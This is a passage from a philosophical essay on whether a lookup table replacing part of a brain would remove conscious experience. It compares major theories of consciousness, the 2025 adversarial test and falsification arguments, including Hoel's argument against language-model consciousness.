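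A table in the broadcasting network is harder to judge. If it replaces a few thousand of the long-fibred neurons, the processors still receive the selected information, so the broadcast still takes place. If it replaces the whole network, the processors receive the right signals, but the device reads the outcome from a row of the table, so no ignition occurs and no items compete to enter the workspace. A supporter of the theory would have to say whether the competition is part of being conscious or only the brain's way of choosing what to broadcast. If the table also replaces the processors and sends signals only to the muscles, no broadcast can take place because no processors remain to receive it.

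The theory may also explain something other than experience. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026) point out in *Beyond Cortical Signatures* that a theory of when information becomes globally available explains access to that information, and that its success is not direct evidence about what experience is like. Someone who thinks there is more to experience than access can agree that the workspace receives everything it needs and still ask whether the apple looks red to anyone.

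### Higher-order theories

According to higher-order theories, a person consciously sees red only if their brain also represents them as seeing it. One state represents the apple, and a second state represents the first. Supporters disagree about what the second state contributes. In some versions, it occurs in the prefrontal cortex and supplies the content of the experience. These versions predict that replacing a visual circuit with a lookup table would remove none of the experience, because the table would send the prefrontal cortex its usual signals and the person would still be represented as seeing bright red.

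In other versions, the second state only makes conscious a content that the visual areas hold, so it matters whether the table holds that content. The table's current label may represent red because red light causes it and it has the usual effects. But someone might also require similar shades to produce similar internal states, as they could in a population of neurons, and arbitrary labels don't meet that requirement. If neither the label nor another visual area represented red, the second state would represent a perception of red that no longer existed, and supporters of these versions would have to decide whether the person still experiences red.

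A table in the circuit that holds the second state could have a much larger effect. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige mention a version in which the awareness state varies along only one dimension, while the space of perceptions is much richer. If a small circuit held that awareness state, and if reading a row of the table doesn't count as representing one's own perception, a small table there could end all visual experience.

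### Recurrent processing theory

According to Victor Lamme's theory, now usually called recurrent processing theory, looping activity in the visual areas is enough for visual experience. The loops arise because signals travel forward from the eyes through one visual area after another, while later areas send signals back to earlier ones.

The table removes every loop among the neurons in the patch. If the experience depended on those loops, the apple no longer looks red to the person, or no longer looks any way at all in that part of the visual field, even though their reports are unchanged.

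It is less clear whether the loops between the patch and other visual areas survive the replacement. Signals still travel from the table to later areas and back, and the returning signals affect which row the device reads next. If only the pattern of signalling matters, the loops survive with the device as part of them. *Consciousness in humans and non-human animals* follows Block in classing recurrent processing as a biological theory, which identifies consciousness with particular biological states or processes. On that reading, a loop through a table might not count, but the same is true of a loop through silicon neurons.

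A transition table has a loop of its own, because each label helps to determine the next. Supporters who care only about the pattern would also need to explain why this loop is not enough, perhaps by requiring many parts that influence one another. A history table doesn't raise this problem, because its log only gets longer.

Because the theory separates experience from report, it implies that people can have experiences they can't report. The visual table requires the reverse, a person who sincerely reports an experience they don't have. Evidence of unreportable experiences would not establish that this can happen.

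### How integrated information theory assesses a system

Integrated information theory starts from experience instead of from behaviour or the brain. In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) list properties they think every experience has, such as being unified and definite, and infer what a physical system must be like to have them. Their main requirement is that the system affects itself as a whole.

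To check this, a researcher works out how strongly the system's present state constrains its own previous and next states. The researcher then imagines cutting the connections between the system's parts in every possible way, and finds the cut that makes the least difference. The system's score depends on how much that cut changes. If some cut changes nothing, the system is only a collection of separate parts and scores zero.

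Two small circuits from earlier sections illustrate the method. In the first, neurons A and B each fire if their own outside line is on or the other has just fired. Suppose A's line stays off and B's stays on. Each neuron then does whatever the other has just done, so the pair's present state determines its next one. If we cut the connection from A to B by replacing its signals with random noise, B becomes equally likely to fire or stay silent. Cutting the connection from B to A does the same to A. Since every cut makes a difference, the pair scores above zero.

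In the second circuit, A and B both send signals to C, and C sends nothing back. A cut that blocks signals from C to the other two changes nothing, because there are none to block, and the circuit scores zero. Any device that only passes signals forward scores zero for the same reason. Its first parts take their input from outside, and its last parts have no effect on the others. (Inside a brain, C's output might eventually return to A and B through other neurons, and all of them could then belong to a larger group with a higher score.)

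Many overlapping groups of neurons in a brain may score above zero. The theory calls a group a complex if it scores higher than every group that overlaps with it, and holds that only complexes are conscious. A second quantity, Φ (phi), measures how much experience a complex has by adding up the constraints that its parts, singly and in groups, place on one another. The pattern of these constraints determines what the experience is like. Φ depends heavily on wiring. *From cacophony to hierarchy (2026)* compares a network that mostly passes signals forward, with a Φ of 0.48, and a highly recurrent network of varied parts, with a Φ of 11,452.

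According to integrated information theory, systems that behave identically can differ in experience. Albantakis and colleagues describe three devices that could each open a tollgate after eight coins. Each device has three on-off units and passes through eight states in the same order, so a single transition table with states labelled 0 to 7 would describe all three. But the units affect one another differently in each device. Φ is 21.01 for the first device and 3.64 for the second. The third splits into two smaller complexes because one unit sends signals to the other two but receives none from them, so the theory implies that the device as a whole has no experience.

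### What the theory implies for the table

Supporters of integrated information theory think a person's main complex lies mostly towards the back of the cortex, so the neurons in the patch may well have belonged to it. The table probably wouldn't be part of that complex. The theory doesn't rule out silicon as such, but in *Consciousness*, Tononi and Koch (2014) suspect that a digital computer would break down into many tiny complexes, because each transistor is connected to so few others. The electronics of a lookup table would presumably do the same. Constantly exchanging signals with its neighbours might not make the table part of the main complex either, since Tononi and Koch say a loop can leave the complex and return to it without becoming part of it.

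The neurons around the table would fire as before, but their contribution to experience would change. Albantakis and colleagues show how this can happen in a network of five units. All five form a complex, in which 21 single units or groups of units have an irreducible cause and effect, and Φ is 10.79. A silent unit still contributes because it could have been active, but if something holds it permanently silent, it drops out of the complex. This leaves a complex of four units, with 14 single units or groups that have an irreducible cause and effect. Φ falls by more than two-thirds, to 3.31, partly because the other four units can no longer form groups with the fifth.

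A table in the visual cortex would therefore remove the colour from one place and also every group that included a neuron from the patch. This would alter the person's experience as a whole, perhaps very slightly. As in Mogensen's neural holism, each part's contribution depends on the rest. We can't infer from the five-unit network how large the change would be in a brain, and Tononi and Koch acknowledge that nobody can calculate these quantities precisely for a realistic system.

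Even if the whole table counted as one large unit of the complex, the groups that the thousands of replaced units formed with one another would still be gone. The theory allows large units as long as the coarser description gives a more irreducible system than the finer one.

The position of the table matters as much as its size. The cerebellum contains 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, but it consists of small modules that work largely independently, and people who lose most of it don't complain that their consciousness has diminished. On this theory, replacing part of the cerebellum with a table would remove no experience. Elsewhere, slightly enlarging a table might have a drastic effect. Tononi and Koch imagine gradually weakening the 200 million fibres that connect the two hemispheres until a minimal further reduction suddenly splits one experience into two. If they are right,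 Chalmers can't assume that a tiny replacement never causes an abrupt change.

In integrated information theory, whether the whole-brain table has any experience depends on how it is built. A history table only passes signals forward, so its integrated information is zero. Tononi and Koch say that a forward-only system that behaved just like a person would be a "perfect" zombie. A transition table has some feedback, so it might have a minute experience, though one nothing like the person's. Under the theory, even a light sensor connected to a one-bit memory has some experience.

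This verdict on forward-only systems is hard to defend independently of the theory. Tying experience to efficiency would not justify it in every case. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence (2015)* notes that in an example from Tononi and Koch, the forward-only twin needs more components than the system with feedback. But *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies (2019)* describes a forward-only twin with exactly as many states as the original, so that twin needs no extra memory. Anyone who thinks that only the original has experience must therefore hold that feedback matters even when it doesn't make the system more efficient.

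### Illusionism

Illusionists deny that experience has qualia. They think we need to explain why people judge that it does. One explanation, attention schema theory, is that the brain attributes awareness to itself because it contains a model of its own attention.

The visual table changes nothing that an illusionist wants to explain. The circuits that form judgements about experience are outside the table and receive their usual signals, so the person still judges that the apple has a vivid red look. Illusionists think it is a mistake to ask whether the look is really there, over and above the judgement and its effects.

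If a table replaced the judging circuits, the person would still say the words "the apple looks bright red", but an illusionist would need to decide whether anyone was making that judgement. Block's doubts about his conversation machine apply here. An illusionist can, however, treat judgement as a matter of degree. Judging something normally involves being able to give reasons for it, notice when it conflicts with other beliefs and remember it later. A table might replace the processes behind some of these abilities and leave the others alone, and there may be no further fact about whether what remains is a real judgement.

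Many people will find this unacceptable, because they are more certain of their own headaches than of any theory. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige remark that theories of what experience is like, as opposed to theories of access, tend either to require burdensome metaphysical assumptions or to deny what they were supposed to explain. Illusionism does the second, and integrated information theory seems to do the first because it identifies an experience with a structure of causes and effects.

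### The verdicts compared

| Theory | Does the table in the visual cortex remove experience? | Reason | Where a table could have more effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global workspace | No | The workspace still receives and broadcasts the colour | The broadcasting network |
| Higher-order | No, if the second state supplies the content; otherwise unclear | The brain still represents the person as seeing red | The circuit that holds the second state |
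| Recurrent processing | Yes, in one part of the visual field | The loops within the patch have gone | A larger area of visual cortex |
| Integrated information | Yes, and it slightly alters the rest | The patch's neurons no longer belong to the main complex | A place where it would divide the main complex |
| Illusionism | No | The person makes the same judgements | The circuits that form judgements about experience |

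The two theories that predict a loss do so because the table lacks the patch's loops. They would also predict a loss for a chip that calculated the patch's output in a single forward sweep, without looking anything up. They therefore support the sceptic's conclusion about the table, but not the idea that experience depends on computing an answer instead of retrieving it.

### The 2025 test

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports the best-known test of these theories, an adversarial collaboration that compared two of them directly. Supporters of both theories helped design the experiment and agreed beforehand on which results would count against each theory. Researchers committed to neither theory then collected and analysed the data.

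The 256 participants looked at clearly visible faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes. Each image faced left, right or forwards and stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Participants pressed a button when they saw particular targets, so the researchers could separate the effects of seeing an image from the effects of needing it for the task. The researchers scanned 120 people with fMRI, recorded magnetic fields outside the heads of 102, and recorded from the other 34 through electrodes already inside their skulls because they were epilepsy patients.

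| Question | Workspace theory | Integrated information theory |
|---|---|---|
| Which areas carry information about the image? | Prefrontal cortex should. It distinguished faces from objects, but the researchers found no information there about identity and little or none about orientation | Posterior cortex should carry it best, and it did |
| How long does the activity last? | Prefrontal cortex should respond when the image appears and again when it disappears. None of 655 electrodes showed the predicted pattern | Posterior activity should last as long as the image. It did at 25 of 657 electrodes, but information about face orientation soon faded |
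| Which areas synchronise? | Visual areas should briefly synchronise with prefrontal cortex. The planned measure did not confirm this, though an exploratory one did | Posterior areas should stay synchronised while the image is visible. The researchers found only brief synchrony |

Ferrante and colleagues consider the missing response when an image disappeared the most serious problem for workspace theory. The participants' experience plainly changed at that point, and the same method detected responses to the change in visual areas. For integrated information theory, the most serious problem is the lack of sustained synchrony, although the researchers could look for it with only 12 electrodes in the earliest visual areas.

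The experiment mainly tested claims about the location and timing of brain activity. Ferrante and colleagues say that the core ideas, broadcasting and integrated information, are hard to test directly, and that supporters could keep them while revising their claims about brain areas. The predictions about the lookup table come from those core ideas. If the workspace were outside the prefrontal cortex, workspace theory would still predict that a table in a specialised visual processor removes no experience.

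Some of the results bear on the visual table. The participants saw which way the faces were turned, yet this information was largely missing from the prefrontal cortex. Ferrante and colleagues ask whether the prefrontal cortex broadcasts only categories and abstract concepts. Other parts of the workspace may broadcast the finer details. But if nothing broadcasts them, the experience of a detail such as the colour at one spot may depend on the visual areas themselves, and workspace theory's prediction about the table would be wrong. The same result counts against higher-order theories in which the prefrontal cortex supplies visual content, which are the versions that most clearly imply that the table removes none of the experience.

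The posterior results support the sceptic less than they may seem to, because recurrent processing theory and many other theories also predict that visual areas carry information about what a person sees. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige argue that a test like this one challenges a type of prediction rather than a single theory, because several theories share the prediction. Finding the information in visual cortex doesn't show whether experience depends on the loops there or on what the visual areas send elsewhere.

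### Since the test

Later assessments have been no more encouraging. *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?* (Highfield, 2026) reports on a paper in Neuron in which the neuroscientists Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen conclude that the grand theories have not proved their worth. The Transmitter's *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (2026) attributes an impasse in the field to the assumption that waking life is a stream of conscious representations. If that assumption is wrong, a patch of visual cortex may often support no separate item of experience that a lookup table could remove.

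Animal experiments may provide more data on the two main theories. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes planned experiments on mice and non-human primates. These could provide recordings from single neurons, which the 2025 study lacked.

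## Could an experiment settle the question?

Experiments on consciousness usually depend on what people say or do. In a typical one, researchers flash an arrow on a screen, follow it with a larger shape that may hide it, and ask whether the participant saw the arrow. They then compare brain activity when the participant says they saw it with activity when they say they didn't. This method can't be used to test the lookup table, because the person gives the same answers before and after the replacement. A scan would show the device, but researchers would still have no way to check whether the person's experience had changed.

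### Removing the loops

*The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) uses this difficulty against theories that tie consciousness to how a system's parts affect one another. It mainly targets recurrent processing theory and integrated information theory, which both require loops. The argument rests on the mathematical result that any network with loops can be converted, or "unfolded", into a network without loops that turns the same inputs into the same outputs, to any desired accuracy.

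The two neurons from the merging example, each of which can make the other fire, illustrate one way to do it. To unfold three time steps, an engineer builds three copies of each neuron. The copies for step one send their signals to the copies for step two, which send theirs to the copies for step three. Each copy acts once, and no signal returns to an earlier copy. These six units do what the two neurons did, but only for three steps. Unfolding a day in one-millisecond steps would take 86.4 million copies of each neuron.

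Doerig and colleagues imagine an operation similar to the lookup table replacement, in which a surgeon replaces the brain areas that process sound with an implant that has no feedback loops. The implant receives the same electrical pulses as the original areas and sends out the same pulses in response, so the patient still says they enjoy the sound of rain. The argument has four premises.

1. Scientists study consciousness using physical measurements that rest on people's reports.
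2. Every network with loops has a counterpart without loops that has the same inputs and outputs, and vice versa.
3. No experiment can tell the two networks apart without looking inside them.
4. Researchers can't assume from the start that some kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, because they are trying to find out how the two are related.

If supporters of a loop-based theory accept that the patient still hears the rain, their theory is false. If they insist that the patient no longer experiences sound, nothing the patient says or does could support that claim, so Doerig and colleagues conclude that the theory is outside science.

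A history table has no loops either, so the same reasoning applies to it. But the argument is about which theories scientists can test. If it works, no report could confirm that the table removed some experience, though the table might still have done so.

Evidence from ordinary brains may not help. Networks without loops usually need many more neurons, and a skull has little room to spare, so human brains would contain loops even if experience depended only on the loops' effects. To find out whether the loops themselves matter, researchers would have to remove them while preserving all their effects. Those effects include what the person reports, so researchers couldn't use the reports to tell whether the experience had changed.

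### Looking inside

According to *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020), a blog post that summarises one published defence of integrated information theory, the theory's defenders answer that it is fair to consider a human's known internal structure when comparing the human with a black box. The post says that where the original argument treats two systems as indistinguishable, these defenders in effect add the words "except for consciousness".

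Recordings from inside a system can show how it works. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares a looped network of four noisy units with a chain that only passes signals forward. The looped network has an integrated information of 0.28 bits and the chain has none, but their outputs follow exactly the same probabilities after a fixed delay. An experimenter who only sets the input and reads the output at that delay could run a million trials without gaining any evidence about which network is which. Recording one interior unit would give odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, and recording all four would give the same odds after about four.

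The recordings have to be thorough, though. In another four-unit example from He and colleagues, leaving one unit unrecorded makes it impossible to distinguish networks whose integrated information differs by as much as 1.13 bits. They also treat integrated information only as a quantity to measure. Their method could establish that a device has no loops, which we would already know from its design, but not that experience needs loops.

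*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) similarly argues that unfolding makes two systems equivalent at their boundary without making their mechanisms equivalent, so a theory can consistently treat them differently. It deliberately leaves open whether the part of the mechanism that unfolding removes has anything to do with consciousness.

Critics of loop-based theories think this reply undermines the theories' own evidence. Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, point out that integrated information theory starts from what people report about their own experience. If the theory also implies that experience has no influence on reports, they say, its supporters can't trust the reports they based it on.

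That is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that reports and experience are unrelated in general. But a sceptic about the lookup table need only claim that experience normally helps to cause reports and that the table has taken over this role. The sceptic can then accept the evidence from ordinary brains and distrust only the patient's reports, although no report from the patient could show that this distrust was justified.

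### Predictions and inferences

Kleiner and Hoel (2020), in *Falsification and consciousness*, argue that the difficulty affects almost every theory of consciousness, including those that say nothing about loops. They distinguish two ways of getting from data to experience. A *prediction* applies a theory to data about a system's internal workings, such as a brain scan. An *inference* relies on reports or other behaviour and doesn't depend on the theory. In symbols,

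pred: O → E and inf: O → E

where O contains the datasets an experiment could produce and E the possible experiences. A prediction may leave several experiences open. A dataset o counts against the theory if the inferred experience is not among the predicted ones, or

inf(o) ∉ pred(o).

The patient with a table in the visual cortex shows how this works.

| | What the person says about the apple | Inferred experience | Recurrent processing theory's prediction | Workspace theory's prediction |
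|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the operation | "It looks bright red" | Red | Red | Red |
| After the operation | "It looks bright red" | Red | No red in that place | Red |

Kleiner and Hoel call a change like this a substitution. The reports stay the same, but the theory's prediction changes so much that no experience fits both the old prediction and the new one. The experience inferred from the reports is the same before and after the change, so it must conflict with at least one of the two predictions.

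A single conflict might only mean that the inference was wrong. Kleiner and Hoel think a theory has a serious problem if a substitution exists for every report the experiment could produce, because then either the theory is false or every inference from a report is mistaken. They prove that such substitutions exist whenever internal data can vary while the reports stay fixed, provided the theory makes at least two incompatible predictions. Their examples of substitutes include neural networks with extra internal units and general-purpose computers. They also mention "astronomically-large look-up ledgers" but set them aside as less reasonable examples.

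A theorist could avoid these conflicts by basing predictions on the reports themselves. If a theory equated experiencing red with being able to report red, researchers would know before any experiment that its predictions would match what they inferred from the reports. Kleiner and Hoel regard such a theory as unfalsifiable. They put behaviourism in this category, and arguably some versions of workspace theory, which Doerig and colleagues had thought were safe. Depending only on reports therefore makes a theory trivial, though it avoids the risk of being false from the outset that comes with depending on internal workings.

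Other sciences rarely face this choice. A physicist who thinks temperature depends on the motion of molecules can measure that motion and compare it with a separate thermometer reading. A brain scan and a person's report both come from the person's physical state, and researchers have no separate measurement of the experience to compare them with.

### Which reports should count?

One could resist the argument by accepting reports only from humans, whose brains we have independent reason to trust. Kleiner and Hoel reply that this would discard evidence from animals. If a complex animal behaved as though it were in pain and a theory implied that it felt none, researchers would have to accept the theory. They also suspect that substitutions are possible within human brains, especially once experimenters intervene in them. The patient with the lookup table is an example, since nearly all of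 their brain is still human tissue.

*Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) makes explicit that an experiment can falsify a theory only relative to some procedure for inferring experience. Two researchers could agree about every measurement but disagree about whether the theory had failed if only one of them believed the patient's report. The paper warns against choosing the procedure to suit the data. A sceptic should therefore say before the operation which replacements would make a report untrustworthy, and give reasons that don't depend on the result.

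Ganesh (2020) offers a different, functionalist reply in *No Substitute for Functionalism*, claiming to prove that no substitutions exist for a broad class of functionalist theories. If a theory's predictions depend on the function a system carries out, a replacement with the same function does not change them. Hoel later answered this kind of reply by arguing that a theory is trivial if its predictions can change only when the inferences change. A functionalist who describes the function neuron by neuron can more easily avoid this objection, because that description includes details that can't be learned from reports. But then a merged table changes the function, and the theory's prediction may change while the reports stay the same.

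Kleiner and Hoel's proof applies when substitutes are available across a whole experiment. In *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, Hoel (2025) says it is unclear how much "partial substitutions", which produce conflicts in only some cases, should count against a theory. A lookup table in one patch of the visual cortex may well be a partial substitution, since it would affect the theory's predictions about colour in that place but not about most of the person's experience. The argument is therefore least informative about the scenario in which a loss would be hardest to detect.

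Researchers can still gather indirect evidence. If one theory explained the reports of experience from people with ordinary brains far better than its rivals, researchers could reasonably apply it to the lookup table, just as astronomers use laboratory physics to study the insides of stars. But two theories may make the same predictions about every ordinary brain and differ only about devices like the table. Researchers would then have to choose between them on grounds such as simplicity.

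### Hoel's argument from lookup tables

Kleiner and Hoel set lookup tables aside, but Hoel relies on them for his argument in a later paper about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

1. A lookup table has no internal process that a theory could use as a sign of consciousness. Only a theory based purely on inputs and outputs could count the table as conscious, and such a theory is trivial.
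2. A very simple neural network, with one layer of units between input and output, can match any such table. In the extreme case, it has one unit for each row. A network with fewer units compresses the same information, but Hoel thinks that compression can't be what makes something conscious, because engineers can vary it without affecting the outputs.
3. A network of this kind can also match the outputs of a language model as closely as anyone likes.
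4. A theory that counts the language model as conscious but not the table gives different verdicts on systems with the same outputs, so substitution falsifies it. A theory that counts both as conscious is trivial.
5. Language models are therefore not conscious.

Hoel extends the reasoning to theories about computation by considering the shortest program that produces a given set of outputs. If a theory treats that program differently from a longer one with the same outputs, swapping one for the other falsifies the theory. If it treats all programs with the same outputs alike, the theory is trivial because only the outputs matter.

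The last step assumes that a trivial theory is false. Hoel acknowledges this and offers a weaker conclusion for anyone who rejects the assumption, which is that no scientifically informative theory could count a language model as conscious. The distinction also matters for the brain table, because there might be facts about someone's experience that are impossible to test.

Hoel (2026), *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)*, treats the lookup table as an "anchor point", a system with the least possible potential for consciousness, and recommends designing artificial intelligence to be as much like it as possible. Hoel argues that if the stored entries themselves supported experience, books would be conscious too. This is a reason to think that a table on its own has no experience. It doesn't show that putting a table in a patient's brain would remove any of the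 patient's experience, because the brain would still have plenty of internal activity to which theories of consciousness could apply.

### Continual learning

The substitution argument seems to threaten human consciousness too, so Hoel looks for theories that avoid the argument and proposes ones in which consciousness requires continual learning. A person changes with experience and may answer a question differently the second time. A plain lookup table is not a valid substitute because it always gives the same output for the same input.

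Theories based on learning also avoid being trivial, because they could predict different experiences for two people whose current behaviour gives no reason to infer any difference. One of them may have just learned something that will show up in behaviour only later. Hoel adds that the learning must be going on at every moment of experience. If it paused while the person remained conscious, a static system could be substituted during the pause and the original problem would return. He suggests that every experience may have to leave a trace to be an experience at all, though he regards learning as necessary but not sufficient for consciousness.

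If Hoel is right, replacing the circuit with a table that can't learn might remove experience, but such a table would soon stop matching the circuit anyway. His view of tables that keep up with the brain's learning depends on where they store information about the past.

A transition table whose internal state includes the strengths of the circuit's connections can respond differently to the same signal at different times. Hoel allows that a substitute might learn through changes to its internal memory. Although each change to this table's memory replaces one label with another, the table appears to learn in that way, so his argument gives no reason to call it unconscious.

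Hoel rejects a static table that receives the whole history along with each new input. He doesn't consider it a fair substitute, because the original system never received its history as an input. A chatbot works in roughly this way, since the program receives the entire conversation again before each reply. The brain's history table differs because the rest of the brain sends it only the current signals, which the device adds to its own log. If the log counts as part of the device, the device receives exactly the same inputs as the original circuit. Hoel could insist that looking up a history is not real learning, but he would then be relying on a difference in the internal process, and according to his substitution argument, reports can't confirm that kind of difference.

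### Does the substitute have to be buildable?

julianrdcosta objects that Hoel's comparison needs a table that nobody could ever observe. An inference is supposed to be empirical, so someone has to feed inputs to the table and see what comes out. The objection takes Pythia 12b, the small language model mentioned earlier, as its example. The model's vocabulary has 50,688 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it can take in 2,048 of them at a time. There are therefore 50,688^2048 possible full-length inputs, or about 4.4 × 10^9635, and the table needs a row for each. If a row holds an eight-byte score for every token that could come next, it takes up about 405,500 bytes. Multiplying the two gives the 1.8 × 10^9641 bytes quoted earlier. Data centres covering every planet in the galaxy would fall short by a factor of about 10^9599.

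A commenter on the post, writing as the author of Hoel's paper, says that a substitute need not be buildable. The commenter argues that if physicists could define a machine that would contradict general relativity, they would not ignore it just because it was too expensive to build. The commenter adds that the table is only one end of a chain of substitutes, and that the argument could use the simple networks or the shortest program instead.

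The reply seems right on the narrow point, because a complete table's outputs follow from its definition. But the comparison with general relativity is not exact. The imaginary machine would contradict general relativity by doing something it forbids. The table would do only what everyone expects, and it counts against a theory of consciousness only if we trust the inference from its outputs to its experience. Hoel thinks the table has no experience, so he must treat that inference as mistaken.

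Despite the reply, the objection is right that behaviour can, in practice, be evidence of what is going on inside a system. We can be sure that a fluent chatbot isn't a lookup table, for example, because the table wouldn't fit in the galaxy. But a table that replaced a small circuit could fit on a phone, and we couldn't tell from its signals whether they came from neurons or a memory chip.

### Testing a replacement on a person

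The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed a chip test to find out whether a material such as silicon can support consciousness. Surgeons would replace a person's neurons with chips a little at a time, checking after each step whether any experience had disappeared. Udell and Schwitzgebel object that anyone who needs such a test has reason to doubt what the subject reports during it.

The test measures how well the chip matches the tissue it replaced. Suppose a patient with a new chip says that the left side of the room has turned grey. The neurons that produce this remark must have received different signals from usual, so the chip has failed to match the original tissue. If the patient reports no change, the chip may match very well, or at least well enough for the patient's purposes. Engineers could learn much the same thing on a laboratory bench by comparing the chip's outputs with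 recordings from neurons. A lookup table with the right entries would pass every time, because its designers would have filled it in to match the neurons' outputs.

No existing device comes close to the replacement in the thought experiment. The nearest are probably experimental prostheses for the hippocampus, a part of the brain that is important for memory. These record from one group of neurons, predict how a connected group should fire, and stimulate the connected group to encourage that pattern. They assist the circuit rather than replace it, since the stimulated neurons are still alive, receive their natural inputs and pass signals to one another. If a patient remembers more with the device switched on, the stimulation has helped the circuit work, but that isn't evidence of what the patient would experience if the circuit were missing.

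In *A theory of neural emulators*, Mitelut (2024) makes a more ambitious proposal for a neural emulator, a computer model that would learn to predict an animal's brain activity and behaviour from recordings, without anyone needing to understand how the brain works. Mitelut calculates that recording 15 rodents continuously for two years, at 128 places in each brain and 1,000 times a second, would yield on the order of 100 trillion data points, about as many as in one estimate of the training data for the language model GPT-4. Mitelut claims that a sufficiently accurate emulator could share the animal's conscious states as well as its behaviour.

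This rests on a conjecture that experience depends on which pattern of neural activity occurs, not on what causes it. Mitelut supports the conjecture by citing operations on awake patients, in which electrical stimulation of the brain can produce emotions and new visual images. But like visual implants, such stimulation leaves most of the brain's own interactions in place, so it doesn't show that experience can occur without them.

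Training an emulator would not test the conjecture either. Teaching a model about consciousness requires labeled examples, and Mitelut uses states that a subject can report as the labels. A perfectly accurate emulator would have learned to predict those reports. We would still not know whether it had any experience, for the same reason that we do not know in the patient's case.

### Trying it yourself

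Having the operation might not settle the question even for the patient, who could look at an apple and check whether it still looked red. Other people would have only the patient's word.

But the rest of the volunteer's brain would receive the same signals whether or not the experience of colour had disappeared, so the volunteer would conclude either way that nothing had changed. Their private thoughts would therefore be no better evidence than what they say, at least if those thoughts take place outside the lookup table.

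Some philosophers hold that having an experience gives a person direct knowledge of it. On that view, a volunteer who still sees red knows that the experience has survived. But a volunteer who had lost it would be just as confident and would give the same reasons. Neither could tell from their confidence whether they still had the experience, and their reports would give other people no useful evidence either.

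Removing the table afterwards would not settle the question. The volunteer would remember how the apple had looked during the trial, but the table would have produced that memory by sending the same signals that the neurons would have sent.

If some of the table's entries were wrong, the apple might seem to have a dull patch, and the volunteer would say so. Engineers could then correct the entries until the complaints stopped. But the complaints would stop as soon as the table sent the right signals, whether or not the experience of colour had returned.

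## If the table removes experience, is consciousness still independent of its material?

A silicon lookup table contains no living cells and skips the circuit's internal steps. If it removed some of a person's experience, either difference could be responsible, so the loss alone would not show that experience depends on living tissue.

*Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* describes the main dispute as one between computational functionalists, who think the right computation is enough for consciousness in any substrate, and biological naturalists, who tie consciousness to living systems. But someone who calls consciousness substrate-independent could mean any of three things.

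- The *material claim*: if we change only what a system is made of, and nothing about how its parts affect one another, its experience stays the same.
- The *organisation claim*: there is some grain, such as that of neurons, at which two systems with the same functional organisation have the same experience, however much their finer details differ.
- The *behaviour claim*: two systems that would give the same outputs for all possible inputs have the same experience, however differently they work inside.

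Each claim is stronger than the one above it. The behaviour claim implies the other two, but the material claim could be true even if the others are false.

Suppose a table replaces fifty neurons and the person loses some experience of colour. Their behaviour would be unchanged, so the behaviour claim would be false. The organisation claim could survive in a more limited form, but its supporters could no longer treat the fifty neurons as a single component, because the organisation described that way hasn't changed. The material claim would be unaffected, because the replacement changed more than the material. Integrated information theory already predicts that the table would remove some experience, but it doesn't rule out experience in silicon as such.

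### Four circuits that add

We can separate the effect of the material from the effect of the method by comparing four circuits that add two-digit numbers. All four exchange the same signals with the rest of the brain.

1. *Neurons that compute.* This is the original circuit, which adds each column and passes on a carry.
2. *Chips that compute.* One chip replaces each neuron, and the chips pass on the same carry.
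3. *Chips that look up.* There are 10,000 chips, one for each pair of numbers. Each chip responds only to its own pair and sends the stored answer.
4. *Neurons wired to look up.* Living neurons replace those 10,000 chips, with the same connections.

In the last circuit, the numbers might arrive on 200 lines, one for each possible first number and one for each possible second number. Each line would connect to 100 of the 10,000 neurons, and a neuron would fire only if both of its lines were active. When 23 and 45 arrived, exactly one neuron would fire, and its outgoing fibres would signal 68. No surgeon could wire a brain this way, but real neurons can respond to two signals that arrive together. Every cell would be alive, use oxygen and release neurotransmitters, but none would carry a digit from one column to the next.

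Suppose the original neurons support some experience of adding. The other three circuits might keep or lose that experience, and we would learn what it depends on from which ones keep it.

| Chips that compute | Chips that look up | Neurons that look up | What the experience depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it | Lose it | Lose it | Organisation |
| Lose it | Lose it | Keep it | Material |
| Lose it | Lose it | Lose it | Both |
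| Keep it | Keep it | Keep it | Neither |

In the first row, the two lookup circuits lose the same experience although only one contains silicon, and the chips that compute lose none, so the change in organisation must be responsible. We can't tell from patients' reports which row is correct, but anyone who expects a lookup table to remove experience should be able to say which row they mean. The idea that a table "only looks things up" supports the first row, and gives no reason to think that silicon itself removes experience.

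### How fine must a copy be?

Functionalists who accept that the table removes experience have to say which details of the organisation a replacement must preserve. Chalmers's gradual-replacement argument works neuron by neuron, and at that level of detail the chips that compute have the same organisation as the original circuit. The two lookup circuits also have the same organisation as each other, so they support the same experience by his principle that systems with the same organisation have the same experience. The principle doesn't determine whether that experience matches the original.

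In the discussion that followed *How sure are you that brain emulations would be conscious?*, Yudkowsky set a finer standard, at the level of synaptic compartments, the small sections into which modellers divide neurons and their connections. He wanted researchers to verify that each simulated compartment behaves like its biological counterpart, as far as anyone can detect, and he wanted the emulated person to report no difference. If an emulation passed both tests, he would not bother to consider that it might not be conscious. He compared that worry to wondering whether a brain made of gold might be conscious while your own is not.

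This standard led a commenter to ask why anyone would stop at synapses. Nobody would insist on simulating every atom, so Yudkowsky presumably accepts that engineers can replace some groups of small parts with simpler equivalents. The commenter asked why they could not also replace a group of neurons with an efficient algorithm that has no synapses in it. The commenter argued that a theory requiring a matching inner structure would be ugly if it required the match down to nine orders of magnitude below the size of a person and no further. On this view, either the structure should have to match at every scale, or matching the overall function should be enough.

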